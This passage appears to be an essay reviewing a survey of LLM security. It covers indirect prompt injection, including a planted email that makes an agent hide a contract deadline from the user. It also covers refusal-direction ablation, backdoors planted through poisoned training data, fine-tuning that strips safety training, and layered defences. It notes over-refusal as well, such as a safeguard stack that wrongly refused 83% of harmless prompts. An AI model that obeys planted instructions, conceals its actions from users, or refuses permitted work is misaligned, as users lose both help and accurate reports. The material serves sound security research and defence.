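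- **Remove the logit-bias setting.** The survey knows of no way to recover the full probabilities without it. By the time of the journal version, most providers and OpenAI's latest models did not offer the setting.
- **Change the architecture.** A model without the bottleneck wouldn't have this weakness, but a provider can't easily convert an existing model.

Removing the setting is an unusually clean remedy by the standards of this field, at the price of a feature that some customers used.

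Other leaks come from measures that make models cheaper to run. Some models send each token to one of several specialised sub-networks, each with limited capacity. Hayes and colleagues showed in 2024 that when a provider processes several users' queries together, a malicious query can push another user's tokens into a less suitable sub-network. As defences, they suggested shuffling the queries, increasing the sub-networks' capacity and making the assignment partly random. The journal version also lists a 2025 paper by Gu and colleagues on prompt caching, in which a provider stores computations from recent prompts for reuse. An unusually fast reply can reveal that someone has already sent a similar prompt.

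### Instructions hidden in retrieved pages

The survey illustrates infusion attacks with a 2023 case in which someone asked Bing's chatbot for the best films of 2022 and received a fraudulent link offering an Amazon gift voucher. A web page that Bing retrieved contained instructions in white text, which a reader wouldn't notice. Microsoft later warned that it might demote or remove sites that hide such instructions. This helps somewhat with web search but doesn't protect an assistant that reads a firm's email.

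The 2025 agent competition suggests that this class deserves more attention than jailbreaks typed by users. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports that indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct ones 5.7%. For forbidden actions, such as an unauthorised purchase, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The gap is large, although this wasn't a controlled comparison because participants chose their own methods and targets.

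Dziemian and colleagues made the attacker's task harder by usually requiring an attack both to cause a harmful action and to leave no sign of it in the agent's final answer. In one scenario, a marketing email contained instructions to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary, so the user would see a normal summary and miss the deadline. In their competition, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

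These rates are much lower than 27.1%, but the two competitions used different scenarios and criteria, so the difference doesn't show that agents became safer in a year. The later competition also showed attackers the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which real attackers rarely know, so its organisers treat the rates as an upper limit for single-turn attacks. Some progress between generations is visible, though. When the organisers reran the successful attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on the newer Gemini 3 Pro.

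An attack that rarely succeeds can still be a problem for an agent that reads thousands of documents a day. One template, which told the model it was inside a simulation, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models with only small wording changes. Attacks can also spread, as Cohen and colleagues showed in 2024 by building a worm from prompts that made a model copy them into its output, where other models could read them.

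### Inference attacks

Someone with access to a model's weights can weaken its refusals without a clever prompt. Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction v in 13 open chat models. Subtracting it from the activations made the models refuse less, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. Verma and colleagues conclude that refusal is "notably superficial", since so much of it depends on a single direction. Ball and colleagues' results suggest the same, because successful GCG strings, which are added to the prompt, mostly work by pushing the activations along that direction.

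The survey's inference class also includes attacks on how software picks tokens and how it splits text into them. A 2025 paper by Geh and colleagues, for example, concerns unusual ways of splitting the same text. These attacks are mainly the provider's concern when a company rents a model. They also mean that the refusals of a downloaded open model offer little protection against a person who controls the computer it runs on.

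### Poisoned training data

In 2023 Wan and colleagues showed that as few as 100 poisoned examples in the instruction data could make a model treat a chosen negative phrase, such as "this talentless actor", as positive. Developers often collect such data from public sources, to which outsiders can contribute. The same year, Xu and colleagues planted a backdoor by changing only the instructions, not the examples or their labels, which makes the poisoned data harder to spot. Further training did not easily remove the backdoor.

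Rando and Tramèr poisoned the human preference data to plant a trigger word that unlocked harmful answers to any request. This required poisoning much more data, about 5% for a model with 13 billion parameters. The data first trains a reward model, which then trains the language model, and the backdoor has to survive both steps.

In the preprint, Verma and colleagues reported finding no work on backdoors planted in pre-training. The journal version cites a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, who poisoned 0.1% of the pre-training data and could still measure the effects after safety training. In a collection of a billion documents, 0.1% is a million documents.

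In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that an attacker may need far fewer poisoned documents. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and about 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the data. In a collection of a billion documents, 250 would be 0.000025%. The researchers saw the same pattern when they poisoned fine-tuning data.

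One person can write 250 web pages, so this changes the estimate of who could carry out such an attack. But the main experiment planted a simple behaviour, in which the model produced gibberish after a trigger phrase. It is uncertain whether a constant number of documents would also be enough for much larger models or for subtler behaviour, such as adding security flaws to code. Zhang and colleagues tested several kinds of harm and whether they lasted through later training, so the figure of 250 documents doesn't simply replace their figure of 0.1%.

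Finding a backdoor after training is difficult. In a 2024 competition that Rando and Tramèr ran, teams had to recover triggers planted in preference data. One of the best solutions compared how a poisoned and a clean model represented each token and looked for large differences. Another repeatedly recombined random strings and kept the most effective ones. The first method requires a clean model, which a company that downloads a single model may not have.

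### Fine-tuning that removes safety training

In 2023 Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of several models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, with only 10 to 100 harmful examples. Zhan and colleagues used 340 examples, written by weaker models, to get past GPT-4's safeguards 95% of the time. Lermen and colleagues cut Llama models' refusal rates to below 1% on two standard tests.

Qi and colleagues, among others, also found that harmless data can weaken safety training. Luxi He and colleagues found that many of the most damaging harmless examples contained lists, bullet points or mathematics. A law firm could easily have thousands of documents like these.

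One possible reason is that safety holds only near the weights the developer chose. In 2024, Peng and colleagues described a "safety basin", a region around the original weights within which a model's behaviour stays safe and outside which safety drops sharply. Fine-tuning on a company's own examples changes the weights and may move them outside the basin.

Providers can screen the examples that customers upload. But in 2025 Huang and colleagues used a method called Virus to show that an attacker can adjust harmful examples so that they pass a moderation filter and still undo the safety training.

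## Defences and the role of red-teaming

Verma and colleagues give defences much less space than attacks. They call their treatment a high-level overview, and it mostly compiles methods that other researchers invented and tested. Their table of about fifty defences lists each one's type and whether it is free, but not how well it works.

### Three groups of defence

Extrinsic defences act on a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model itself. The most common is a guard model, which classifies prompts or answers as acceptable or not. A law firm can add one to a model it rents. Another is a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns very low probability. It catches the gibberish strings that GCG produces, but attackers can search for readable strings instead.

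Erase-and-check, which Kumar and colleagues proposed in 2023, is guaranteed to catch a harmful request disguised by up to d tokens added at the end, provided its filter recognises the original request. The software runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token, then without its last two, and so on up to d. One of these versions is the original request, whatever tokens the attacker added.

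The defence needs 21 checks for 20 added tokens. If the attacker can insert tokens anywhere, the software has to try every combination of positions, so a 100-token prompt with up to three insertions needs 166,751 checks. The guarantee depends on the filter's accuracy and doesn't cover an attacker who rewrites the request as a role-play. Checking many versions also makes the filter more likely to flag a harmless prompt.

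The survey describes a method for handling retrieved documents, called isolate-then-aggregate. The model answers the question once from each document, and software combines the answers. If the firm's assistant retrieves ten court filings and one contains a planted instruction, the instruction can affect only one of the ten answers. The method probably suits short factual questions better than a memo that has to weigh the filings against each other.

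Intrinsic defences change the model itself, usually through more safety training. One version trains the model to put safety first when it conflicts with helpfulness, because many jailbreaks exploit that conflict. Another, the instruction hierarchy, trains the model to rank the developer's instructions above the user's, so that a malicious prompt can't override them.

Adversarial training has the model practise against attacks:

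min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ) ]

Here x is an input, δ is the attacker's change to it, θ stands for the model's weights and L measures how badly the model does. The inner step finds the most damaging change, and the outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the damage. This is harder with text than with images, because nobody can change a word by a tiny amount. Latent adversarial training, which Casper and colleagues proposed in 2024, avoids this problem by changing the model's internal values instead of the words, so developers don't have to write the prompts that would cause the failure.

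Safety training can also make a model refuse harmless questions. The survey's example is "How do I make someone explode with laughter?"

Some holistic defences combine several methods. AutoDefense, for instance, divides the work among several models, with one judging the intent of an answer and another making the final decision. The survey also includes changes to part of the system's design, such as removing the logit-bias setting, so the category is something of a catch-all.

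The survey's grouping of defences doesn't show who can use each one. It lists safer ways of picking tokens as extrinsic because they leave the weights unchanged, yet it classes an attack on token selection as an attack on model internals. A firm that rents a model from a provider can add a filter but usually can't change how the provider's software picks tokens.

### Whether layers fail together

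Verma and colleagues recommend stacking defences, which they compare to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes don't line up. They expect this to work because the mistakes of different defences are "likely to be uncorrelated". They offer no measurements to support this assumption, although much of their case for stacking depends on it.

Suppose two filters examine the same prompts and miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the harmful ones. If ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that gets past both is:

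p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If two filters each miss 10% of the prompts they should catch, the share that both miss is 0.01 + 0.09ρ, where ρ is the correlation between their misses. Independent filters together miss 1%, a tenth of what one filter misses alone. Filters with a correlation of 0.5 miss 5.5%, and filters that always fail on the same prompts miss 10%, so the second adds no protection.

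*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) makes the same point about techniques for preventing an AI catastrophe. If ten techniques always fail together, using all ten gives no more protection than using one. It concludes that researchers should often prefer a less reliable technique that fails in different situations. In the filter example, adding an independent filter that misses 30% lowers the total miss rate from 10% to 3%, while adding one that misses only 10%, but the same 10% as the first filter, leaves the rate at 10%.

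Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested the assumption in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* and cited the survey as an example of advice that relies on it. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model, and attacked it with 100 harmful requests. The safeguards included a guard model, two detectors that read the model's activations, and an aggregator that compares the answers the model gives to slightly altered copies of a prompt.

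Some requests are easier to get past any safeguard, so two safeguards can appear to share a weakness when they merely fail on the same easy requests. As a baseline, Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack twice on the unprotected model and found a correlation of 0.62 between the two runs in which requests succeeded. Only five of the 21 pairs of safeguards had a higher correlation, by at most 0.026, which is well within the measurement error. Among pairs without the guard model, the difficulty of the requests accounted for 71% of the association. The safeguards weren't independent, but the study can't show that any two of them shared a technical flaw.

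A firm that buys such a stack would care more about the total protection than about why the safeguards overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed's estimate of that total, based on separate tests of each safeguard, was too optimistic in every comparison precise enough to judge. On its own, the guard model cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while the aggregator cut it to 65% and the other five safeguards made no clear difference. Against a second kind of attack, the guard model let through 19%. More generally, researchers have repeatedly broken published defences by adapting their attacks to them.

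False alarms can also add up across layers. The full stack wrongly refused 83% of harmless test prompts, more than the 60% predicted from the separate tests. Having independent errors across layers helps with missed attacks but makes this problem worse. If seven filters each wrongly block 5% of harmless requests, together they block 30% when their errors are independent and only 5% when their errors coincide. The survey sensibly recommends that testers record wrongful refusals as well as successful attacks.

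Alotaibi and Ahmed tested Vicuna-7B and, as a second target, Llama 2. Both are old models, so the percentages don't describe the safeguards around current commercial systems, which may be better tuned. A second layer is still useful if it blocks anything the first one misses, even if their failures are correlated. But the results are a good reason to test the whole stack instead of multiplying the scores of its layers.

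### Prompt injection and SQL injection

The survey compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack on databases, and suggests that separating user input from instructions could help. SQL is a language for giving commands to a database. If a website builds a command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, the visitor can type something that the database will run as a command. Programmers solved this with parameterised queries, which put the visitor's text in a marked slot that the database never executes.

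In December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, objected to this comparison in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A database handles commands and data differently, so a programmer can enforce the boundary between them, but a language model receives both as a single sequence of tokens, with no boundary to enforce. Developers can mark untrusted text as data or train the model to prioritise their instructions, but these measures only make the model less likely to follow planted instructions.

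David C therefore thinks that prompt injection may never be fully preventable. He describes a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted component that an outsider can always trick into misusing its powers. He advises developers to limit those powers with ordinary software, and to choose another technology if they can't accept the remaining risk. He also passes on the rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. An assistant reading a stranger's email then couldn't send the firm's files anywhere, because the stranger isn't allowed to.

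The objection shows that the comparison fails as a description of the model, but the system around the model can include something like a parameterised query. David C points to a 2025 design by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, in which one model turns the user's request into a program before it sees any untrusted text, and a second model without access to tools reads that text. A planted sentence can then corrupt a value in the program, such as a date or a name, but it can't add a new action. The survey makes a similar recommendation, to isolate tools from each other and control how they interact, which is more useful advice for the law firm than the SQL comparison.

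Microsoft's red team is more hopeful about the long run. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) expect prompt injection to become like the buffer overflow, an old flaw that still exists but that better design has largely contained. In a buffer overflow, too much input spills into a program's memory and can run as code. David C would question the comparison, since computers can also enforce a boundary between code and data in memory. The two sides differ less on what to do now. Bullwinkel and colleagues tell developers to assume that a model given untrusted input may produce any output.

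### Who should test, and what

Because defences offer few guarantees, developers have to test them by attacking their own systems. The survey treats red-teaming as a complement to other evaluation and governance. Benchmarks remain useful for comparing models and checking that an old failure hasn't returned. Bullwinkel and colleagues show how a red team can explore a harm that benchmarks don't yet measure. As models became more persuasive, Microsoft's red team connected one to speech software to see whether it could run a telephone scam. Such findings can form the basis of new benchmarks.

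Verma and colleagues recommend choosing red-teamers according to the entry point being tested. Journalists, ethicists and legal scholars, who can recognise a serious failure in their field, can test the application's input, while programmers test the programming interface. At the law firm, a litigator would notice that the assistant had cited an overruled case, and a programmer could run ten thousand phrasings to find which ones produce the error.

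Testers can work top-down from a list of risks, or bottom-up by attacking first and sorting the failures afterwards. The survey recommends combining the two, because people who work from a list may miss whatever isn't on it. It also recommends testing the whole system, and using long conversations as well as single prompts. Testing each component separately wouldn't reveal a prompt that copies itself from one model to the next.

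The scoring needs checking too. Automatic judges sometimes count a made-up answer as a dangerous one, which exaggerates an attack's success. Scores on many safety benchmarks also improve with a model's general ability, so a better score may not mean that the model is safer.

### Human and automated testers

The survey says that automated tools find less varied failures than people do, so human testers remain essential. It bases this partly on a 2023 study by Kour and colleagues, in which human attacks covered many aspects of harm while a model's attacks clustered together. Such clustering is likely when a program is rewarded only for success, because it can keep repeating whatever works.

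Later methods also reward novelty. Rainbow Teaming, which Samvelyan and colleagues introduced in 2024, searches for attacks that are both effective and different from each other. The survey itself cites a 2024 paper by Beutel and colleagues whose automated attacks were about as diverse as those of human testers. Its general statement about variety was therefore already doubtful when the journal version appeared. The models that write the attacks have also improved considerably since then.

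Human testers also repeat themselves when short of time. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, found that crowdworkers with 30 to 50 minutes per task tended to stick to the kinds of harm that were easiest to produce. The variety of testing seems to depend at least as much on time and incentives as on whether the tester is human.

The survey has better evidence that people are more effective than automated methods in long conversations. It cites a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which human attackers succeeded more than 70% of the time over several turns, far more often than automated attacks did. That result also predates the current generation of models, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

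People have a more lasting advantage in judging the results. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that models could recognise hate speech well enough but were less reliable in specialised fields such as medicine and cybersecurity. Microsoft's team also tested how chatbots respond to users in distress, where a reply can do harm without breaking any obvious rule. The Bloomberg study of automatic grading for legal research also suggests that people have an advantage in judging results.

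Automation is most useful for testing at scale. Microsoft's PyRIT tool generates prompts, runs known attacks and scores the answers, and repeated runs can show how often a failure occurs. To test an image generator for gender bias, Microsoft's team sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the pictures by hand. The tutorial *DAMAGeR* (Nagireddy, Feffer and Baldini, 2025) likewise recommended balancing manual and automatic testing.

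### Why attacks come back

A developer can block an attack with a filter or train the model to resist it. The survey warns that such a fix may be too narrow, or may disappear in the next version of the model. It cites Breitenbach and Wood at Dropbox, who tracked the repeated-word attack on ChatGPT and found that the first fix stopped the original form but not its variants. A prompt can also stop working after an update although nobody has fixed the underlying weakness, so the failure of an old attack is weak evidence that a model is safe.

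Verma and colleagues recommend recording each attack, its variants and its fixes, as security teams do for ordinary software, and rerunning the tests after each change. Fixes can also cause new problems, as watermarks did in Verma's later study.

Microsoft's team used repeated rounds of attack and repair when preparing its Phi-3 models, and it doesn't expect the process to end. According to theoretical work that Bullwinkel and colleagues cite, if a model has any chance of producing an output, some sufficiently long prompt will elicit it. They conclude that a realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

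### Security theatre

Feffer and colleagues doubt that red-teaming can do all that companies and governments expect of it. They examined six exercises, including those for GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. All six found problems, but none led to a decision not to release the model. Only half published specific examples of what they found, and outsiders often couldn't tell whether the developer had fixed the problems. Feffer and colleagues conclude that offering red-teaming as an answer to every risk comes close to "security theater", meaning measures that reassure people without protecting them.

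The fact that all six exercises were followed by a release doesn't prove that the tests were for show, since the developers may have fixed enough to justify going ahead. Feffer and colleagues could only study what the companies had disclosed, and they also report that every exercise revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. Their strongest criticism is that the rules around the tests were vague, because an exercise can't be failed if there is no agreed threshold for failure.

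Another complaint, made in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), is that red teams concentrate on technical flaws in models and neglect the broader practices of military and computer security. The survey's advice to look beyond prompts to training data, suppliers and outside tools is partly in line with this. But the survey leaves ordinary software flaws out of its scope, and Microsoft's experience suggests that red teams should look for them. Its red team found that an outdated component in a video-processing product let a malicious file reach internal systems. The flaw was outside the language model, and a tester who used only the survey's four classes of attack could have missed it.

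Bullwinkel and colleagues start with the damage a product could do where people use it, then work back to the ways an attacker, or an ordinary user by accident, could cause it. Listing entry points, as the survey does, is a good way to make sure that no route is forgotten, but it doesn't show which route matters most. The law firm would need both approaches, perhaps starting with a false citation in a court filing and then tracing every way it could get there. These lessons come from a company describing its own work, without a controlled comparison, though they draw on more than 80 operations.

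Tests of a single product cannot detect some harms. Nagireddy and colleagues ended their tutorial with a session on these harms, including the effects of many organisations relying on the same model. If every employer in a city used one model to screen applicants, the same person could be turned down everywhere, even if each employer's own test results had looked acceptable.

To make red-teaming more accountable, Feffer and colleagues drew up a list of questions to answer before, during and after an exercise. Verma and colleagues endorse the list and say that their threat model answers some of the questions. The threat model helps specify what the testers are attacking and how much access they have, but it can't settle how much risk is acceptable, who must fix what the testers find, or who can stop a release. Feffer and colleagues point out that conflicts of interest may keep a company's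 own testers from ever recommending that a release be stopped, while outside testers might recommend it but usually lack the power to stop it.
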